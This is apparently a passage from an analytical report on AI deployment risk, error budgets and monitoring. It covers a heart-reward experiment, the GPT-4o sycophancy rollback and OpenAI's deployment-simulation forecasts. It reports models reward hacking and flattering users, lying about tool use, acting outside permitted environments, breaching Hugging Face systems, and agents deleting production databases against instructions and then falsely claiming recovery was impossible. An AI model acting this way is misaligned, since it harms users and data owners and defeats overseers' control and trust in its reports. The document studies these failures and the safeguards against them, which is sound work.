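OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its case how much the approval reward contributed. Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the hearts that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. About one answer in 1,000 receives a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week.

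The researchers trained a small model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
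|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still continuing the conversation. Per million answers, this version received 280 more hearts and said "bye" in about 20,800 more answers.

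Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at the higher weight, but the share of answers with "bye" nearly tripled at the lower weight too. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even when one person sent many of them.

Meta could see that rewarding hearts made answers less helpful because it scored helpfulness separately, and that score fell by 16% at the higher weight. OpenAI had no comparable score for sycophancy. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, a high enough score for hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness, and a minimum helpfulness score prevents this. A developer would also need a separate check on accuracy, because the model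 that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

### Failures that users reward

An error budget counts failures that someone notices, but users reward flattery even though it is a failure. If OpenAI had counted each thumbs-down as an error, HH would probably have used less of the budget than the version before it. Under a scheme like *The CASE Framework*, which gives an agent more autonomy when more of its budget remains, a flattering agent would therefore gain autonomy. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is useful for finding faults, but the absence of one is poor evidence that an answer was good.

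ChatGPT's flattery mostly came in conversation, but a coding agent can flatter through its actions, for example by praising a programmer's plan to store passwords unencrypted and then carrying it out. As with the insecure database query in the Composer example, training on users' acceptances would reinforce the flaw. Counting this as a failure requires a judge other than the user and a standard other than the user's satisfaction. A second model may not be a safe judge. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one.

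### Whether the rollback kept the harm small

One could read the episode as a case where tolerating failure worked well. OpenAI released an imperfect model, users complained, and the company withdrew it within five days. It then published an unusually detailed account, which Willison compared to a good postmortem of an outage. OpenAI argues that real use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss.

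OpenAI acted quickly, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG had been in use for about four weeks before HH, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt in the meantime, but it acknowledges that such instructions have less effect than training. Users' complaints therefore led OpenAI to withdraw the version whose flattery was absurd enough to mock, but a milder form of the same fault lasted for months.

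Nobody knows how much harm the update did in those few days. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no count. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, but these cases were not confined to late April. The seven lawsuits that the Tech Justice Law Project helped to file in November 2025 also concern GPT-4o as a product rather than this update alone, and their claims are allegations.

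Medical records don't isolate the update's effect either. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at one American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Clinicians documented 24 of the cases after GPT-4o first came out in May 2024. But that period makes up about 57% of the time the study covers, and more people were using chatbots by then. The study can't establish that GPT-4o caused any of the cases.

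The evidence is therefore too thin to show whether the harm from the update itself was serious or small. The rollback limited how long people used HH, but OpenAI had set no limit on how many people would use it or what they might do on its advice. Restoring an old model also could not undo any decisions users had already made, such as stopping medication or ending a friendship.

OpenAI could also have learned much of the lesson without releasing a worse version. Its testers had doubts, and it could have tested for sycophancy. The company says one of its biggest lessons was realising how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could have learned that by studying how people used the previous version, though hardly in a laboratory.

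### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to expert testers, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

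OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some improvement on the test was to be expected. Early A/B tests are better evidence because they used real traffic. In those tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

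OpenAI has published less about how it now uses user approval. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, a measure on which HH did well, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI also still faced commercial pressure. After some users found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI made it warmer. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy, so OpenAI was at least checking for it by then. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of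 the year. The published scores don't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that users like because of a tester's doubts, which is the decision it got wrong in April.

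## OpenAI in 2026: replayed conversations and limited use by staff

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached the public before the company withdrew it. In 2026 OpenAI described two ways of finding failures earlier. One is to replay old conversations, with a new model writing the replies, and count the bad ones. Users never see these replies. The other is to give the new model to a limited number of OpenAI staff and monitor what it does.

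### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the replay method, which it calls Deployment Simulation. Engineers take recent conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for specific kinds of bad behaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for real use. After release, the engineers run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

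The user's messages are real, so the engineers don't have to simulate people, which Cursor found hard. They replace only one reply, so they never need a user's response to something the old model didn't write. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The method could still miss a fault that grows as a model builds on its own earlier replies, as flattery might.

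Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They used only conversations from people who let the company use their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may be less accurate for the people and tasks they left out.

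For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or sexual material, and nine concerned the model's conduct, such as lying about its use of tools. The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed their main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes that had made the method look better than it was.

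### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all the releases they studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 bad replies per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. Half the forecasts were further off than that, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Five of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 show the range, in bad replies per 100,000:

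| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools best shows the method's value. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the true figure. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have decided to fix the fault first.

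A developer could also assume that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but the researchers' preregistered statistical test found no overall advantage. By their figures, assuming no change also had a median error of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered more, beating the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it selects the behaviours for which assuming no change was most wrong. A developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

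The comparison with OpenAI's older tests is more convincing. Those tests use prompts that engineers selected because they had provoked bad replies. Over three releases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in seven, about as many as random guessing would get right.

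Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an agent that exceeds its error budget. Suppose the forecast for the coding agent with a budget of 200 failures a month were 150. If that were too low by a factor of 1.5, the agent would fail 225 times a month. To allow for an error of that size, the developer would need a forecast below about 133 before releasing the agent. To allow for a factor of three, the forecast would have to be below about 67.

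### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. It was the only new kind of misconduct that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later used software to search the simulated GPT-5.1 conversations for unfamiliar misconduct, and the software found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behavior before release by running the same search.

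This is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. In the next test, they forecast 1.7 instances of the behaviour per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the difference arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. They consider realistic tool responses the harder problem.

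Another advantage of replay over ordinary tests is that models rarely recognise it as a test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified almost 100% of conventional tests.

### Failures too rare to appear

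OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at that rate even once, and one example might not be enough to recognise a new problem. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misconduct, they assumed they would reliably notice one only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 replies, that meant a rate of about one in 35,000.

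On a large service, a failure with a rate below this floor still happens often. If people sent 100 million messages a day, a failure that affected one message in 200,000 would happen 500 times a day. The researchers recommend separate tests designed to provoke rare, severe failures.

Still, engineers can find rarer failures by replaying more old conversations, which requires only more computing power and, unlike a larger canary, doesn't expose more people to those failures.

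### Replaying the work of agents

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because each step depends on what the previous command returned. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems might cause the damage engineers want to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the commands. They started from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They tried to predict how an agent based on GPT-5.5 would behave in the same work.

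The simulating model received the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If a command depended only on the copied code, the model could run it there and return the real result.

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge model the same beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A perfect imitation would score 50%.

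A simulation can fool a judge and still give the wrong failure rate, particularly when the judge is based on the same model as the simulator, as it was here. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave roughly the same rates of misconduct as the real sessions, which is more reassuring than fooling the judge. The method also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which is useful to know before giving GPT-5.5 to staff.

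### Checks by outsiders

Because researchers outside OpenAI don't have its users' conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

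Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either, although the graders use it to detect deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider could therefore roughly check a company's claims about a chatbot, such as whether a fault is closer to one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The researchers didn't show that this would work for agents, whose sessions depend on files and tools that WildChat doesn't contain.

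### Why replay may miss a new way of working

Replay assumes that the new model will meet roughly the same situations as the old one. Let D_old(h) be how often situation h arises with the old model, D_new(h) how often it arises with the new one, and p(h) the chance that the new model fails in it. Replay estimates

Σ D_old(h) p(h),

but the failure rate in real use will be

Σ D_new(h) p(h).

The two are close if people use both models in much the same way. But a new agent might work for hours on problems that the old one would have abandoned after ten minutes. If it reaches a point that the old agent never reached in one task out of 1,000, and does something forbidden there half the time, it will fail one task in 2,000, far above the floor of one in 200,000. A replay of a million old conversations may not contain a single such failure, because none of them includes that situation, and collecting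 more old conversations won't help.

Replaying whole agent sessions reduces the problem, because the new model can carry on for hundreds of steps after the user's last message. But the further it departs from the original session, the less the record helps the simulator, which then invents more of the results. Users also start giving a more capable agent longer and harder work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

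### A model that kept trying

OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation in June 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a change of this kind. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to the model and monitored its behaviour.

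Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the environment it had permission to use. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this, so the company paused access.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into tests and found that model versions which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. The model had also tended to lose track of instructions during long sessions, so the company trained it to retain them. Engineers added a monitor that examines a whole session rather than one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

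Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known failures to test a repair is easier than predicting new ones, but the model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. If it misbehaved in half of all replays, three replays in a row would show no misconduct one time in eight, even if the safeguards did nothing.

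One of the failures that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. If the rating reflects how little harm the command did, it understates the harm it could have done. As Hochstein argued about error budgets, near misses often deserve more attention than small failures.

OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't use the 3/n rule to judge how strong this evidence is.

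### The result that OpenAI could not recall

During one internal evaluation, the long-running model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate, the setting that controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but it submitted them to a public GitHub page, in line with the contest's instructions for entrants.

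OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and begun to use the idea. Six successive record-breaking entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from another AI agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest.

OpenAI closed the submission, which reversed the model's action but not its effect. No one could make the other entrants forget the idea or remove it from the records that depended on it. The failure was therefore unrecoverable, even though OpenAI noticed it quickly and easily reversed the action itself. An undo command, a backup, or restoring the previous version of the model would not have helped either.

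The harm was slight because of what the model happened to publish. OpenAI lost the exclusive use of a training method, and the other entrants gained from it. If the model had been working with a customer's unreleased designs or private messages, the same mistake could have been serious and just as permanent.

OpenAI later disclosed a similar failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, in a public repository. A password is more sensitive than a training method, but its owner can cancel it to prevent further use, which isn't possible with a trade secret or a medical record. A developer sorting failures by severity should therefore consider what an agent can publish.

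### Whether the staff trial was bounded

OpenAI kept the trial small in some respects. Only staff had access, and the company was watching the model and could stop it at any time. Employees were also better placed than most customers to understand the risk. OpenAI gained the most from the lessons and bore much of the trouble itself.

But an agent can affect people outside the group allowed to use it. The contest's organisers and entrants had not joined OpenAI's trial, yet they found the model's work in their contest. The model made the submission during an evaluation rather than ordinary staff use, and an evaluation is safer than real use only as long as the agent's actions stay inside it.

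OpenAI also hasn't published any limit it set in advance, such as a number of incidents that would end the trial or a kind of failure it would not accept. It sensibly paused access after several incidents that concerned it, but that is not the same as having an error budget.

OpenAI concludes that its experience supports releasing models in stages, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. The trial supports that view, since it revealed failures the tests had missed. It doesn't show that OpenAI had to connect the model to the real contest to learn about them. In a sealed copy of the contest, with an imitation of the public page, engineers might have seen the model submit the result without anyone outside the company receiving it. The copy would have needed much stronger barriers than the ones the model got past.

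### How OpenAI's tolerance tightened

OpenAI had a much more serious failure in July 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that its models broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face during internal tests of hacking ability, for which some safeguards had been deliberately reduced. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

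On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023.

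The August rules changed how OpenAI staff respond to unconfirmed alarms. If the monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the work. An ordinary error budget lets work continue until the recorded failures reach the limit, even when staff suspect a failure they haven't confirmed.

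OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A team with an ordinary error budget might save that money and accept more failures, but OpenAI decided that the saving did not justify breaches by its strongest models.

The new arrangements soon failed in real use. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert had the highest priority, that was about five times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed.

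OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Although this single breach had apparently done little harm, OpenAI responded almost as if its error budget were zero. It had responded less severely to the long-running model, pausing staff access to that one model after several incidents. OpenAI may have become stricter, but its models had also become more dangerous, so the same breach could have had worse consequences in September than in May.

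Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks of going ahead. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, which already use them, because new models can behave in unexpected ways. A safety case could have helped with the long-running model, because its developers would have had to explain why tests on less persistent models should apply to it.

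In November the company introduced a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. In September this could have saved most of the two and a half hours. It would not have shortened the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged the alert, and staff may still take up to 30 minutes to decide whether to intervene. Stopping a model also doesn't retract anything it has already published.

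On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped these measures into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese, describes the safeguards at each stage in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping models off the internet and monitoring them, because it can't yet count on training alone to make them behave. Other models continually test the barriers by trying to break through them.

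OpenAI treats letting staff use a new model as a large increase in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. Before that step, engineers replay records of earlier Codex work with the new model to see how it tends to behave. Each stage can reveal failures that the other would not. Staff who use Codex must generally run a program that checks risky actions and sends them back for review.

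OpenAI now investigates every safeguard failure, even if it caused no harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the whole process. Outsiders have a smaller role. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the Hugging Face breach, and third parties test the most capable models before release.

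People outside OpenAI, though, still mostly depend on the company to notice failures and tell them. In June, one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, but according to TechSpot, the Australian authorities didn't hear about the incident until September.

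## Agents that deleted production databases

OpenAI's control system can stop a model within 35 seconds, but an agent can delete a company's database faster than that. Coding agents did this to Jason Lemkin's business in July 2025 and to the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Both feared the data was gone for good, but eventually recovered it from copies the agents hadn't destroyed.

### Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025

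Replit sells a service in which people describe an app and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* describes nine days and more than 100 hours of work with the agent.

The app had only one database, so the agent was developing and testing on live records. Lemkin hadn't realised this. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

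The agent then falsely reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack showed that Replit's documentation already described a rollback of the whole development environment, which in this case included the live data. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to that documentation. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quoting the magazine Fast Company, credits Replit.

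A false report like this can turn a recoverable failure into a permanent one. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch or let the period for restoring it run out. He told Nolan that he would challenge such a claim next time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The company began giving apps separate databases for development and production, at first as a beta feature, Digital Watch reported. It also gave the agent access to the recovery documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. Once the databases were separate, the old rollback no longer covered live data. Replit's *Data recovery* therefore describes separate ways to restore a production database, including returning it to an earlier point in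 time and, on paid plans, using scheduled backups.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. With a single command that took nine seconds, it deleted the volume that held the production database.

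Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Replit's agent had made a similar admission. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model generates them afterwards from the conversation. Replit's agent had also just made false claims about the rollback.

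On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Companies that had signed up in the past three months no longer had accounts, though the payment service Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

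PocketOS had its data back by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The rental companies still had to get through Saturday without their records, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered data with the bookings it had rebuilt. The deletion was not a fully recoverable failure, because nobody could have stated the cost of recovery in advance.

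Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he objects that Railway gave every token full control, including the power to delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. The limits he describes restrict where a token works, but Crane wanted to restrict what it could do. A token for managing production domains has to work in production, so even one limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the database there.

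Their accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane wrote before the recovery that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent had deleted both. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. PocketOS had no recent backup that it could restore on its own, and didn't know that Railway had one.

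Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

Railway didn't need this accident to learn that deletions should be reversible. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) acknowledges that the dashboard already had the 48-hour delay. An engineer could have deleted an empty volume through the API and seen that the delay was missing there. Replit could likewise have found its shared database by inspecting its design. In PocketOS's case, the rental companies and their customers suffered much of the harm, while Railway and its other customers gained most of the benefit from the lesson.

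### What makes a deletion recoverable

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but it didn't offer this for deletions made through its API. Whether the same action could be reversed depended on how Railway had built each route. To decide which of an agent's failures belong in an error budget for recoverable errors, a developer therefore has to examine the systems on which the agent runs its commands, as well as the commands themselves.

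Separating test data from live data would have protected Lemkin's records. PocketOS had already done this, but its agent could find a credential that worked in production. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway server that issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools, and argues that an agent there can't "go rogue". That is true only if the agent can't find any other credential. PocketOS's agent bypassed the official tools with a token from a file, and another agent could do the same.

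A delay helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but some failures in the assistant system that Wu studied went unnoticed for weeks. Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. An agent that empties a table or overwrites every customer's address leaves the volume in place, so the 48-hour delay does not help recover the data.

Point-in-time recovery can repair this kind of damage. The database records every change in a log, so engineers can restore an older copy and replay the log up to the moment before the bad command. Railway's guide to backups describes a version that puts the result in a new database beside the damaged one, so engineers can inspect it before they switch over. Neon, whose software stored the data for Replit's apps, could create a separate branch of a database as it stood at an earlier moment, without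 copying all the data. Replit also loaded the code and the agent's memory from that moment, because an agent that remembered later changes might act on records that no longer existed.

Railway advises customers with production data to combine point-in-time recovery with scheduled snapshots and exports they make themselves. If a customer keeps the exports with another company, an agent with full control of the Railway account can't delete them unless its computer also holds the password for the other company.

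How long a company keeps its backups also matters. Railway's *Backups* lists daily copies kept for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent corrupted some records and nobody noticed for 60 days, only a monthly copy would be old enough to be clean, and it might predate the damage by almost a month. The company could then have to reconstruct up to three months of changes.

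Engineers also need to practise restoring backups, because they can't be sure that a backup works until they have used it. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster investigated the loss of a finished season and attributed it to human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the season. One rehearsal would expose a backup that never works, but occasional failures are harder to rule out. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 60 successful restores in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% fail, which would take more than a year of weekly rehearsals. Rehearsals also show how long a restore takes, which Railway couldn't tell Crane.

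### What a shared credential costs

If d is the chance that an agent attempts something destructive during a task, r the chance that the attempt reaches live data, and b the chance that the backup then fails, the rate of permanent losses is

loss rate = d × r × b.

Suppose an agent attempts one destructive act per 10,000 tasks, each attempt has a 10% chance of reaching live data, and the backup fails 5% of the time. The loss rate is 0.0001 × 0.10 × 0.05, or five losses per 10 million tasks. If the credential that reaches the live data can also delete the backup, and the agent deletes both, the backup failure rate rises to 100% and the loss rate rises to 100 per 10 million tasks.

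For the coding agent with 10,000 tasks a month, that is the difference between one permanent loss every 17 years and one every ten months. An ordinary error budget doesn't show this difference, because the agent attempts one destructive act a month in both cases.

The result also shows that a developer should first move the backup out of the agent's reach, which would reduce 100 losses to five. Better training, or an automatic check on dangerous commands like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, might halve the number of destructive acts, which would still leave 50 losses.

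This multiplication is safe only if b is the failure rate in cases where the agent has already reached live data. Those cases are likely to involve an unusually powerful credential, which may also give access to the backup. If it does in one case in ten, b is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the losses nearly triple to 14.5 per 10 million tasks.

Engineers can estimate r and b before an accident happens by trying the credentials on the agent's computer against a decoy database and a decoy backup, with the same permissions as the real ones, and checking what those credentials can delete. Engineers cause the failure deliberately, as in Google's planned Chubby outages, but in this test no customer has to lose anything.

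### How common irreversible actions are

In February 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, based on 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its public API. Its model Claude classified each call using the call itself, its instructions and the preceding conversation. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

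When Anthropic's researchers checked the classification behind these figures, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Involvement was lower for the most complex work (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%). The researchers couldn't reliably separate real use from tests, and for privacy reasons they couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. On the other hand, some of Anthropic's customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe.

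Claude also had to judge reversibility from the conversation, which usually won't mention a hosting company's deletion delay or off-site copies. It could have misjudged the PocketOS command in two ways. It could have missed that a command run for a staging task destroyed live data, or assumed that the data were permanently lost, when Railway in fact restored them.

Even a small share of irreversible calls adds up over a long task. If such calls were spread at random, the chance that a task of 200 calls included at least one would be

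1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

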